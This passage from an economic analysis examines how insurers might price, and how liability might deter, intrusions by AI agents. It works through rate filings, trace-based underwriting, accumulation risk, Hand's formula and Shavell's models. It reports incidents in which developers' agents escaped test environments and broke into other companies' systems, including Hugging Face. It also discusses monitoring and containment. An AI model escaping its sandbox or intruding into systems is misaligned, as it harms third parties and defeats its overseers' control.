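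Insurers have priced new risks with little data before, and some of their calculations are public because insurers in the regulated part of the American market must file their rates with state authorities. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues studied these filings in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*. One insurer assumed a 0.20% chance of an incident and an average cost of $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It allowed 35% of the premium for everything other than claims, which brought the premium to $153. This is the same formula as the example firm's, but with no adjustment for the customer.

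Other insurers start from a base rate that depends on the customer's revenue and multiply it by a series of factors. The most detailed schedules also use the customer's answers to a security questionnaire, according to a summary of the research published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Woods and colleagues reproduce part of one schedule, which can price liability cover for a company of the example firm's size with a $100,000 deductible and a $2 million limit:

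$5,225 (base rate) × 0.82 (deductible) × 1.132 (limit) × 1 (industry) ≈ $4,850

With the same deductible and limit, the lognormal model gives a premium of about $24,000 for agent intrusions alone, five times the premium from the schedule. The comparison isn't exact, because the schedule is several years old and first-party cover costs extra, but it suggests that the model's inputs are somewhat high.

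A schedule like this looks more objective than it is. Woods and colleagues found that underwriters could often set a factor at their own discretion, typically between 0.75 and 1.25. With three such factors, the strictest underwriter would charge the same customer 4.6 times as much as the most generous one.

Zhu thinks an agent's degree of autonomy should be a main rating factor for companies that deploy agents, because it affects how often claims arise and how large they are. An insurer would ask what the agent may do, which actions need a person's approval and which systems it can change. These questions help to price the deployer's policy. They are much less useful for pricing the policy of a potential victim like the example firm, which can describe its own defences but knows nothing about the agent that might get past them.

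#### Working backwards from filed prices

Filed prices also give evidence of what insurers expect to pay. In the schedule above, raising the limit from $1 million to $2 million adds only 13% to the price, so the insurer presumably considers losses above $1 million rare. Woods and colleagues applied this reasoning to rate schedules from 26 insurers in California. They calculated 6,828 prices for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue, at every combination of limit and deductible on offer. They then used a computer to find the loss curve that best reproduced each insurer's prices.

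The insurers differed on the shape of the risk. A gamma curve fitted best for 16 of them, a lognormal for five, and one of three other types of curve for the remaining five. Even the gamma curve missed the filed prices by 22% on average. The researchers then averaged the best curve for each insurer, much as Francis Galton averaged fairgoers' guesses of an ox's weight.

The averaged curve gives the retailer a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. This figure is usable and close to the 2% assumed for the example firm, though it covers liability from every kind of cyber incident. The expected loss of $428,000 a year is much less reliable, because more than half of it comes from losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, which one insurer's curve implies for a retailer with $50 million in revenue. Capping each loss at $10 million reduces the expected loss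 to roughly $40,000 a year.

The weakness is hard to avoid, because an insurer pays the same amount whether a loss exceeds the limit by a dollar or by a billion. Its prices therefore contain no information about how far losses exceed the highest limit it sells, and the researchers acknowledge that any estimate beyond that limit is extrapolation. They also treated the insurers' expenses and profits as losses, which makes the estimates too high.

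Once insurers file separate rates for AI agents, researchers could apply the same method to those rates. The result would summarize what insurers believe. If the insurers are guessing, averaging their guesses improves the estimate only when their errors differ.

#### Judgement, tests and near misses

Expert judgement can estimate a risk well even when there is little accident data. Trout and colleagues point to early nuclear insurers, who had very few accidents to learn from and put the chance of a serious one at about 1 in 400 for each year that a reactor runs. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report from the same period as the insurers' estimate had put the chance at 1 in 20,000. But those insurers sent engineers to inspect the plants, and few cyber insurers have had comparable access to an AI developer's systems. The nuclear estimate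 is also only one case, so it is limited evidence that expert judgement is reliable in general.

Trout and colleagues propose using test results where claims data is missing. Performance evaluations, which run an agent under normal conditions, would be used to estimate how often it fails. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail, would help show how bad a failure could get. Their pricing formula multiplies severity, probability and usage, adjusts for the system's design, its industry and accumulation, and adds a profit margin.

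Tests have the advantage of measuring the current model. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so a claim from a year ago would concern agents that could complete tasks only an eighth as long. But testing also risks causing intrusions, since most of the known break-ins by agents happened during tests.

There are more near misses than claims to learn from. Suppose 1,000 firms report 100 agent intrusions in a year, of which two were expensive and 98 did almost no damage. Based on claims alone, a firm's yearly chance of an expensive intrusion is about 0.2%. If engineers conclude from logs and replays that one intrusion in ten would normally turn out expensive, the estimate rises to 1%. The premium is then five times as high and depends almost entirely on the engineers' one-in-ten estimate. Replays like Anthropic's,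 of the run in which its agent stopped by itself, could support such an estimate.

Insurers would need to hear about near misses before setting a premium. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will voluntarily report incidents that could damage their reputation, and expect that some disclosure will have to be mandatory.

### Pricing from an agent's recorded actions

Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says agents are hard to price because they leave a thin audit trail and because the same agent may behave differently from one run to the next. A better audit trail would help with both problems, because an insurer could examine many recorded runs instead of relying on a product description.

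Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, have developed the most detailed method of this kind. They call it trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of an agent's actions, and the method prices one episode at a time, meaning one customer, one task and one trace. It works in five steps:

1. Fixed rules sort each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting. No language model makes these judgements.
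2. Each action gets a score for how hard it is to undo, multiplied by a weighted sum of four other scores: how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened and how clearly the log shows that the agent caused the result.
3. The risk score R for the episode is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the worst fifth of actions.
4. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R)) converts R into a probability of failure.
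5. The expected claim is that probability times the expected payment, given the customer's assets, the deductible and the limit, with a discount if the log makes it hard to prove that the agent caused the loss.

The premium is the expected claim plus 5%, plus a charge for extreme losses. That charge is a fraction (lambda) of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

The price depends as much on the customer as on the agent. The researchers assume that a customer that only looks things up exposes $2,000 of assets on average, a software company $35,000 and a financial firm $250,000. The same mistake would therefore lead to very different prices for these customers.

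#### A $12,324 premium for one task

In the researchers' worked example, a customer asks an agent to fix how a program reads dates and then update a live database. Eight of the agent's ten actions only read or test something, so they score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and updating the live database without a trial run scores 0.621. The episode's risk score is 0.290, which gives a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. With a lambda of 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium is $12,324.

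No sensible customer would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one database update. The researchers estimate that an engineer could review such a step for $80, so the customer should pay for the review instead. The premium is useful here mainly as a warning before the agent does anything irreversible.

The result is also sensitive to how many actions are averaged. A fifth of ten actions is two, but the example uses only the worst one. Averaging the worst two lowers the expected loss to about $3,800 and the chance of failure to about 13%, which is below the 15% threshold at which the researchers would have stopped the agent.

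#### What the tests found

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. A flat price for every customer missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price missed it by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per episode and financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. Flat pricing would therefore tend to cause adverse selection, in which overcharged customers leave and the insurer, left with the riskiest ones, has to raise the price again.

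The drop from $17,700 to $569 is weak evidence that the method would work in practice. The simulation picks a true probability of failure for each episode and then generates the agent's actions from that probability, with a little noise added. The actions therefore nearly reveal the probability that the pricing method has to estimate.

Real traces were much less informative. The researchers scored 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents and tested how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one. Their model ranked 64% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss, 55% for the single score R, and 68% for a neural network trained on the same kind of data. The formula in step 4 can't change how runs are ranked, so the 64% must come from a model that uses more information than the price formula does.

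The method looks more promising for deciding when to call in a person. On 1,000 real coding runs, it selected 18.8% of episodes for review or other intervention and cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but intervened in 51.3% of episodes. A simple rule that flagged every dangerous type of action intervened in 25.7% and left that average at about $5,000. The losses are again the researchers' estimates, since no insurer had paid claims on these runs.

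A second expert reviewed 300 of the labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but in the reviewed file the reasoning behind the loss was rated fully convincing in only 53.7% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit doesn't confirm the dollar amounts, whose scale they took from 31 public cases. Those cases range from an $812 dispute over an airline chatbot to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a health payments company.

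Better measurement didn't make the simulated insurer safe either. With lambda at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising lambda to 1.0 increased that share to 79.8%, but the higher price reduced the share of simulated deployments for which cover was worthwhile from 79% to about half. These simulations gave the insurer no outside capital or reinsurance, so they exaggerate how often a real insurer would fail.

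#### Why the method doesn't fit agent intrusions

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents in a defined role, with fixed tasks and permissions. They prove that the number of past episodes an insurer needs grows with the number of features it must track, and a role keeps that number finite. The required history also grows with the fourth power of the largest possible loss, so doubling that loss multiplies the required history by 16. They explicitly exclude agents that explore freely or create new goals. The method therefore doesn't cover an agent that leaves a test and breaks into another company's servers, since that agent has by definition left its role.

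The scoring also overlooks losses from reading data. Reading scores zero because it is easy to "undo", and the method assumes that an action with a score of zero can't cause an insurable loss. The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal mostly read files, but the response still kept government security staff working overnight. In the public database of 10,037 cyber incidents that the researchers used to check their categories, 93% involved exposed private data or secrets. A version for agent intrusions would have to score entering a system without permission, whatever the agent does once inside.

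An insurer also needs access to the traces. The developer's or deployer's insurer could make access a condition of the policy. The example firm's insurer has no contract with the company whose agent might break in, so it would still have to price the risk without the traces.

### When one cause hits many policyholders

So far the premium treats the example firm as if it were the insurer's only customer. Now suppose the insurer covers 10,000 similar firms, each with a 2% yearly chance of an intrusion. It expects 200 claims a year. If the intrusions are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year departs from the average, is:

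√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

Even a very bad year, three standard deviations above average, brings only 242 claims. The insurer can plan for that.

If any two firms' chances of an intrusion have a correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

Variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 10,000 firms, even a correlation of 0.05 makes the last bracket about 501. The standard deviation then rises from 14 to about 313, which is more than the expected number of claims.

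Since the number of claims can't be negative, a standard deviation of 313 around an average of 200 means that some years have far more claims than average. This could come from a shared event, such as a faulty update to a widely used model, with a 1% chance each year. The insurer would have about 169 claims in a year without the event and about 3,300 in a year with it. It could go decades without seeing the event and wrongly conclude that it was charging too much.

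With the $5 million limit, each claim costs the insurer $1.36 million on average. At $42,000 per policy, the insurer collects about $417 million a year in premiums. The shared event costs it about $4.5 billion, so to survive it needs roughly $4.1 billion in capital on top of that year's premiums. If investors want an 8% annual return for putting that capital at risk, the insurer must pay them about $326 million a year, or $33,000 per policy. The original premium leaves only $146 million for expenses and capital combined.

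Adding the $33,000 brings the premium to about $74,000. The firm would pay as much as its expected yearly loss for a policy that covers little more than a third of that loss. Some firms would still buy the policy because a loss of several million dollars could ruin them, but many wouldn't.

Xu and colleagues prove that when a shared event can raise everyone's losses, selling more policies can't remove all the uncertainty in the average claim. In this example, an insurer without enough capital for the shared event has about a 1% chance of failing each year, whether it covers 10,000 firms or 10 million.

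The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation from AI is low or manageable for now, but expect that to change quickly. They report that three developers' models account for more than 80% of deployments and that three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing behind them. The danger is smaller because each developer sells several models that fail in different ways, many software companies keep a second developer's model as a backup, and developers fix flaws quickly. A backup keeps a company's service running, but it doesn't help the victims of agents that have already broken in.

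### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 gives a sense of how large losses can be. Russian military hackers released the malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it wiped computers around the world. Xu and colleagues list losses of about $300 million each for the shipping company Maersk and for FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

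The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which involved no attacker, cost Delta about $500 million by the airline's own account. Parametrix, which models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the update cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of that. The insured part, about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, is at most 7% of a year's cyber premiums worldwide. Insurers could absorb that amount, partly because many policies don't pay for the first hours of an outage and many companies recovered quickly.

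A large agent intrusion could spread to companies that nobody had chosen as targets, as NotPetya did, and it could start with a mistake at a trusted supplier, as the CrowdStrike outage did. The closest example so far, the malicious package from one of Anthropic's agents, ran on only 15 systems. That is far smaller than either disaster, and there are too few cases to estimate how likely a larger one is.

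Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to estimate how large cyber catastrophes in general could get. They started with 24 events over 30 years that each cost at least $1 billion. They then used a language model to find smaller events with multiple victims, the "kittens", in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and estimated their cost from the number of victims. Small and large events followed the same pattern, with events ten times larger being five to seven times rarer. If the pattern continues, an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion should occur about once every 206 years.

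The standard premium formula assumes a finite average loss, but under that pattern the average is infinite unless event size has a ceiling. If events ten times as large are only five to seven times rarer, each tenfold step up in size adds 1.4 to 2 times as much to the expected loss as the step before. There must be a ceiling, but the estimated average loss depends largely on where the analyst sets it. The 206-year figure is also best treated as a rough guide, because it extrapolates from five years of claims to an event 100 times larger than any of them.

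### How insurers limit accumulation

Insurers of AI risks currently rely on two tools that Trout and colleagues call blunt but effective: exclusions, such as one for large outages at AI developers, and limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A lower limit on each policy greatly reduces the insurer's loss in a shared event. If the insurer of the 10,000 firms sold limits of $1 million instead of $5 million, the event would cost it about $1.8 billion instead of $4.5 billion, but 85% of each firm's expected loss would be uninsured.

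An insurer can also cap its total payments for a particular cause. Zhu recommends separate overall limits for AI losses, so that these claims can't use up the cover a customer bought for other risks. Xu and colleagues suggest lower limits for the riskiest tasks. They also suggest coinsurance, in which the customer bears a fixed share of every loss. Coinsurance of 20% would cut the insurer's cost in the shared event by at most a fifth. It would also give the customer a reason to be careful, which helps mainly when the customer runs the agents.

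Reinsurers can also take on part of the loss. Cyber insurers already pass on about half of their premiums to reinsurers, according to Trout and colleagues, which is a sign of how much they worry about shared events. If the insurer with $1 million limits passed on half of its premiums and claims, its own cost would fall to about $0.9 billion. The reinsurer would take on the other half, plus similar shares from other insurers whose customers are exposed to the same models. It can diversify by also covering hurricanes and earthquakes, which faulty models don't cause, but it still needs capital for the agent losses and will charge for it. For losses too large for reinsurers, proposals include industry pools and government backing.

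Insurers could set all of these limits more precisely if they knew which customers depended on which models. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks this, and they want insurers to record it as cyber insurers already do for their customers' cloud providers. These records would be incomplete for agent intrusions, because a victim needn't be a customer of the developer whose agent breaks in. An insurer of Hugging Face could have listed every AI service the company bought without learning that OpenAI was about to test its agents.

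## Whether the price makes developers contain their agents

The developer can do more than anyone else to prevent an agent intrusion, because it decides what its agents can reach, who watches them and when to stop a test. Damages and premiums improve safety only if the developer pays them and they are large enough to change those decisions. No developer is known to have paid anything to a victim of an agent intrusion.

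### The economic test

American judges have a formula for how much care is enough, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo of flour, after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

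B < P × L

Suppose an alarm costs a developer $100,000 a year and removes a 10% yearly chance of a $1.76 million intrusion. The alarm prevents $176,000 of expected harm a year, so a developer that doesn't install it is negligent under this formula.

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) analyzes how liability rules affect the care people take. In a simplified version of the model, a developer spends x on containment, the probability of an intrusion is p(x), and the harm is h. Society is best off when x + p(x) × h is as low as possible. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has that same total as its expected cost, so it spends on containment until another dollar would reduce expected harm by less than a dollar. If it expects to pay only a fraction f of the harm, its expected cost is x + f × p(x) × h, and it spends less on containment.

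Shavell also found a gap in negligence law. A developer that takes reasonable care in every test owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the law gives it no reason to run fewer tests. The gap matters more as agents do more work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to Fortune (2026). Most of that work is presumably harmless, but even a well-contained agent could still get out.

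### How much of the harm comes back to the developer

A developer pays for all the harm it causes only if somebody detects the harm, traces it to the developer and claims the whole loss, and the developer can afford to pay.

In 2026, developers as well as victims were poor at detecting intrusions. Before July, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, and not every run in which a model used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When reporters asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether its agents might have hacked more systems, he said "There could be, yeah", according to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Fortune reported in September that OpenAI also hadn't disclosed its agents' activity on the German wiki.

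Tracing has gone better than one might expect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came forward, whereas human hackers usually hide. But tracing depends on developers searching their own records, and liability gives them a reason not to if they pay only for the intrusions they find. Staying quiet is also risky, since an intrusion that someone else uncovers will probably hurt a developer's reputation more than one it reports itself. Nobody knows which consideration has been stronger, because developers that chose not to search have no findings to report.

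No victim is known to have sued a developer for damages over an agent intrusion. Hugging Face chose not to sue, and neither of the two lawsuits over the break-in at the company would compensate it. Many smaller victims would spend more on a lawyer than they lost.

Even a victim that sues should expect to recover much less than its loss. The example firm lost about $1.76 million. With a 40% chance of winning in court, its claim was worth between $560,000 and $706,000, or 32% to 40% of the loss. If only half of such victims sue, the developer's expected payment falls to between 16% and 20% of the harm. If a quarter of intrusions also go unnoticed, it falls to between 12% and 15%. These figures exclude the costs to the firm's customers, whose claims would be even harder to win.

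Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors shows that a developer can face a large bill under a different kind of law. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion for its use of pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, according to Ropes & Gray (2025). Copyright owners could sue as a group and seek statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or more if the infringement was wilful, without proving any loss. Fortune (2025) reported that damages could have reached $1 trillion if a court had found wilful infringement. Anthropic paid 0.15% of that, but the threat was enough to make it settle before trial. Anthropic's staff had acquired the books deliberately, whereas victims of an agent intrusion have to prove intent or knowledge under the anti-hacking laws. They also have to prove their losses one by one.

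#### Developers that can't pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed how much care a company takes when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose an outside testing company has $10 million in assets and can buy a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The precaution prevents $45 million of expected harm a year. But the company can't lose more than $10 million, so its expected payment falls by only $90,000 a year. If the precaution costs $100,000 a year, the company saves money by doing without it.

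The largest developers could pay for a $5 billion loss. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover it 26 times, although Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, so other creditors would want some of that money. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) warn of much larger damages, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for example if an AI system running critical infrastructure failed. No developer could be sure of paying that. Its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that costs ten times the company's value is no worse for them than one that costs exactly its value.

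### What the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI

OpenAI has spent a good deal because of the break-in, though hardly any of it seems to have gone to the victim.

| Item | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | About 3 million GPU hours, or $4 million to $15 million | Finding out what the agents had done |
| Pause in parts of training | Two weeks, value not public | Time to strengthen containment |
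| Largest planned training run | Still on hold on 18 August, value not public | More testing before it starts |
| New monitoring | About 20% of the computing it monitors | Containment from now on |
| Compensation to Hugging Face | None known | |

A GPU hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. OpenAI staff gave the figure of 3 million GPU hours at a security conference in August, when they described using AI models to search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that the work was probably worth about $7 million, or about $2.33 per GPU hour, but could be worth between $4 million and $15 million depending on the type of chip. The estimate leaves out the cost of staff, lawyers and the outside specialists who helped with the review.

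Forlini cautions that OpenAI may have moved the computing from its research budget instead of buying more. That would still be a real cost, because the chips would otherwise have been used for research, just as the example firm's engineers would otherwise have been building a product.

The pause is harder to value. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no amount. If 100,000 chips, a number chosen only for illustration, sat idle for two weeks, the loss would be 33.6 million GPU hours, worth about $78 million at the same hourly price. The real loss could be far smaller, because other research continued and could have used the chips.

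The break-in was only one of the reasons for the pause, so counting the full cost of the pause as damage from the break-in would overstate the harm. Tests on 7 August suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's internal safety rules. Those rules committed the company to pausing development if a model reached that level. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

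Monitoring adds 20% to the computing used to run the models that OpenAI monitors, though the figure varies a lot between tasks and is often mistaken for a surcharge on training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its computing goes to running those models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If running them cost $250 million a year, monitoring would add $50 million.

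There is no public sign that OpenAI has settled with Hugging Face or paid it anything. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a 70% margin on the computing it sells. At that margin, the $100 million of computing that Hugging Face requested would cost OpenAI about $30 million to supply.

The main financial penalty for the break-in has therefore been OpenAI's own spending. Such spending gives a developer some reason to contain its agents even if no victim sues, but the amount depends little on the harm. OpenAI would have needed a similar search of its logs if the agents had shut down a hospital, and no search if nobody had noticed them.

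### A containment budget

Suppose a developer can spend $50 million a year on containment. Without it, the developer's agents would break into nine companies a year, and each company would lose $1.76 million. Preventing all nine break-ins would save about $16 million, so containment would cost more than it saved, even if the developer had to pay for all the harm.

Now add a rare disaster. Without containment, there is also a 1% chance each year that an agent causes $5 billion of damage, a little less than the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike outage to the largest American companies. Containment cuts the chance to 0.1%:

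(1% − 0.1%) × $5 billion = $45 million

| Harm the developer pays for | Saving per year | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary intrusions | about $16 million | No |
| Nine intrusions and the disaster | about $61 million | Yes |
| A fifth of both | about $12 million | No |

The containment is worth buying only if the developer expects to pay for at least 82% of the harm. A guess of one fifth for 2026 is, if anything, high, given the 12% to 15% calculated above.

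Nearly three quarters of the $61 million saving comes from reducing the risk of the disaster, and nobody has good evidence about how likely the disaster is. If its probability without containment were 0.5% instead of 1%, and containment still removed nine tenths of it, the total saving would be about $38 million and the developer would be right to refuse containment. Eight known cases are too few to tell which probability is correct, so a developer that wants to spend less can choose a low estimate in good faith.

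#### Buying containment in steps

A developer can buy some containment measures without buying them all. Suppose the $50 million package consists of three measures. The amounts are again made up, and add up to the totals above.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Developer's saving if it pays for a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on call with authority to stop a test | $2 million | $20 million | $4 million |
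| Stronger isolation of tests from the internet | $18 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Monitoring of every action | $30 million | $16 million | about $3 million |

A developer that pays for all the harm buys the on-call staff and the isolation, for $20 million, and leaves out the monitoring, which costs nearly twice what it saves. The full package passed the test only because the cheaper measures saved enough to offset the loss on monitoring. If the harm is underpriced and the developer pays for only a fifth of it, it buys only the on-call staff, the cheapest measure.

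The liability rule also changes the result. Under a negligence rule, a court using Hand's formula would call the developer careless unless it had both the on-call staff and the isolation. With only on-call staff, its agents would still cause about $46 million of expected harm a year, and it would be liable for all of it. Adding the isolation for $18 million would remove that liability, so the developer will buy it if it expects to pay for at least 39% of the harm it is liable for. If it were liable for all harm however careful it had been, the isolation would reduce the harm by only $25 million, and the developer would have to expect to pay for at least 72%. A negligence rule can therefore work fairly well even when much of the harm goes unpaid, but the court has to know what careful containment looks like. If the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, neither rule is enough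 to make it buy the isolation.

OpenAI appears to have missed a precaution that was worth taking at almost any level of damages. Its own technical report says that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company saw its models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. Stopping it would have delayed one set of test results. It is hard to blame that decision on weak damages, because even a developer that expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm should have wanted to stop.

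Shavell's model assumes that someone at the company compares the cost of precautions with the risk. In a large company, the engineers who see an alarm may be under pressure to finish the test, while the legal department, which would handle any claim, may never hear about the alarm. Higher damages would give managers a reason to fix these problems, but wouldn't help the engineers recognize which alarm mattered.

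### Regulators, investors, customers and staff

OpenAI tightened its containment before any court had ordered it to pay anything, so damages can't be the only pressure on a developer.

Some of the pressure came from governments. Attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the break-in, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to WIRED. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes American lawmakers stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A new law could cost a developer far more than one victim's claim. But a bill that may never pass gives a developer only a vague idea of how much to spend on containment, and existing rules have gaps. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames for the break-in.

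Investors may matter more. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the break-in to affect the price of its planned share offering. If an intrusion reduces the value of a $500 billion company by 0.1%, its shareholders lose $500 million, about 280 times what the example firm lost. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called rogue agents "a real investment risk", one that grows as agents get more autonomy and more access to real systems. The analyst expected the risk to lead to legal liability and tighter regulation, among other things. If so, some of the pressure from investors comes from the expected cost of lawsuits and regulation, and the threat of lawsuits will barely lower the share price if investors expect victims to recover very little.

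Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a similar objection. The risk section takes up about 30% of Anthropic's filing, but it covers harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic, as securities law requires. A share price therefore can't be expected to reflect harm the company will never pay for. Chakravorti also thinks investors hoping for enormous returns buy regardless of the warnings.

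Reputation is also a weaker incentive because developers share it. According to Ortutay, Anthropic's filing warns that a serious safety incident involving any advanced AI could hurt the company, even if its own models didn't cause it. A developer that prevents an intrusion therefore also protects its rivals' reputations, and they don't pay it for this. Developers have some reason to push each other towards better containment, but each would like the others to bear the cost.

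Customers probably put more pressure on developers over agents they use themselves than over tests they never see. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI projects because of possible errors and malfunctions, which loses developers revenue. But the market research company in the earlier example wants an agent that won't get it sued, and has no particular reason to ask how the agent's developer tests unreleased models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said it won't pass the cost of the new monitoring on to customers, so they have no reason to object to the monitoring either.

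Staff can threaten to leave. The Next Web reports that by August, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers. Such departures embarrass a developer and make it harder to recruit, but they also remove some of the people who would have argued for more containment. The net effect could therefore be more containment or less.

These incentives compete with the pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI has said it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, and every week of delay gives rivals time to catch up. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's slowdown looked genuine but said its length would depend partly on market pressure.

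### Whether insurance makes companies safer

A developer with insurance has less to lose from an intrusion and so less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. But insurers lose money when their customers have accidents, so they have a reason to make those customers careful. They can charge less for good containment, inspect a company before covering it, or refuse to cover it. Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do some of this work better than governments, because they have better information and pay for their own mistakes. Weil and colleagues apply the idea to AI, where premiums tied to safety standards and certification would give developers a financial reason to meet them.

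Trout and colleagues cite cases where this seems to have worked. In 1894, when electricity was a new fire hazard, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety. Much later, the Closed Claims Project pooled records of medical malpractice claims and used them to advise doctors. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply, while insurance became easier to get.

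#### The record in cybersecurity

The evidence that cyber insurance has the same effect is mostly disappointing. In *Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance* (2018), Shauhin Talesh found that insurers were acting as "compliance managers", offering their customers training, legal advice and response plans. The study did not measure whether those customers had fewer breaches. For *The Technologization of Insurance* (2021), Talesh and Cunningham interviewed 60 people in the industry and studied how insurers used new tools to scan and score companies' security. They concluded that the effect on security was largely symbolic.

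Woods and Moore reached a similar view in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020). Insurers could in theory assess security, demand improvements and help after a breach, but in practice market conditions weakened much of this. An insurer that asks difficult questions risks losing the customer to one that doesn't. Insurers seem to have more influence after a breach, when they often choose the lawyers and forensic specialists.

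In *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022), Josephine Wolff traces part of the problem to poor data. Insurers have struggled to find out which security measures reduce losses, so they can't confidently reward them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) gives one reason, based on more than 60 interviews. Interviewees described how lawyers take charge of investigations after a breach and discourage forensic firms from writing down their findings, because an opponent could use a written report in court. As a result, the insurer learns little from an investigation it pays for.

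That finding weakens the case that liability and insurance will reinforce each other. Fear of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to contain its agents, but also a reason not to write down its analysis of an intrusion. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This could work for a company that needs the insurer's money, but a developer facing a large lawsuit might prefer to give up a modest payment and keep the report private.

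Research since the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021 is more encouraging. *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) describes how heavy losses led insurers to raise prices and require much stricter security, so companies that wanted cover had to improve. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. It found fewer incidents at companies that had adopted certain measures, especially locking down their computers' settings. Companies that do this are probably careful in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that the measures account for the whole difference, but it suggests that insurers are starting to learn which questions to ask.

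Insurers seem able to spread basic precautions once they have learned from large losses which ones matter, but they haven't yet learned this for agent intrusions.

#### Insuring the developer

Most of this evidence concerns the security of potential victims. If an insurer persuades the example firm to protect its passwords better, the firm becomes harder to break into, but OpenAI's tests don't change. Only an insurer that covers the developer can press it to contain its agents. Liability insurance for company directors is a closer comparison, and Baker and Griffith found in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) that insurers did very little to monitor the companies whose directors they covered.

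Policy limits also reduce an insurer's incentive to prevent the worst cases. Suppose the developer with the $50 million containment budget has $300 million of cover, the upper estimate for OpenAI. Cutting the annual chance of the disaster by 0.9 percentage points saves society $45 million a year, but it saves the insurer only 0.9% of $300 million, or $2.7 million, so the insurer won't offer a discount larger than about $2.7 million. The developer still has its own reason to prevent losses above the limit if it expects to pay for them.

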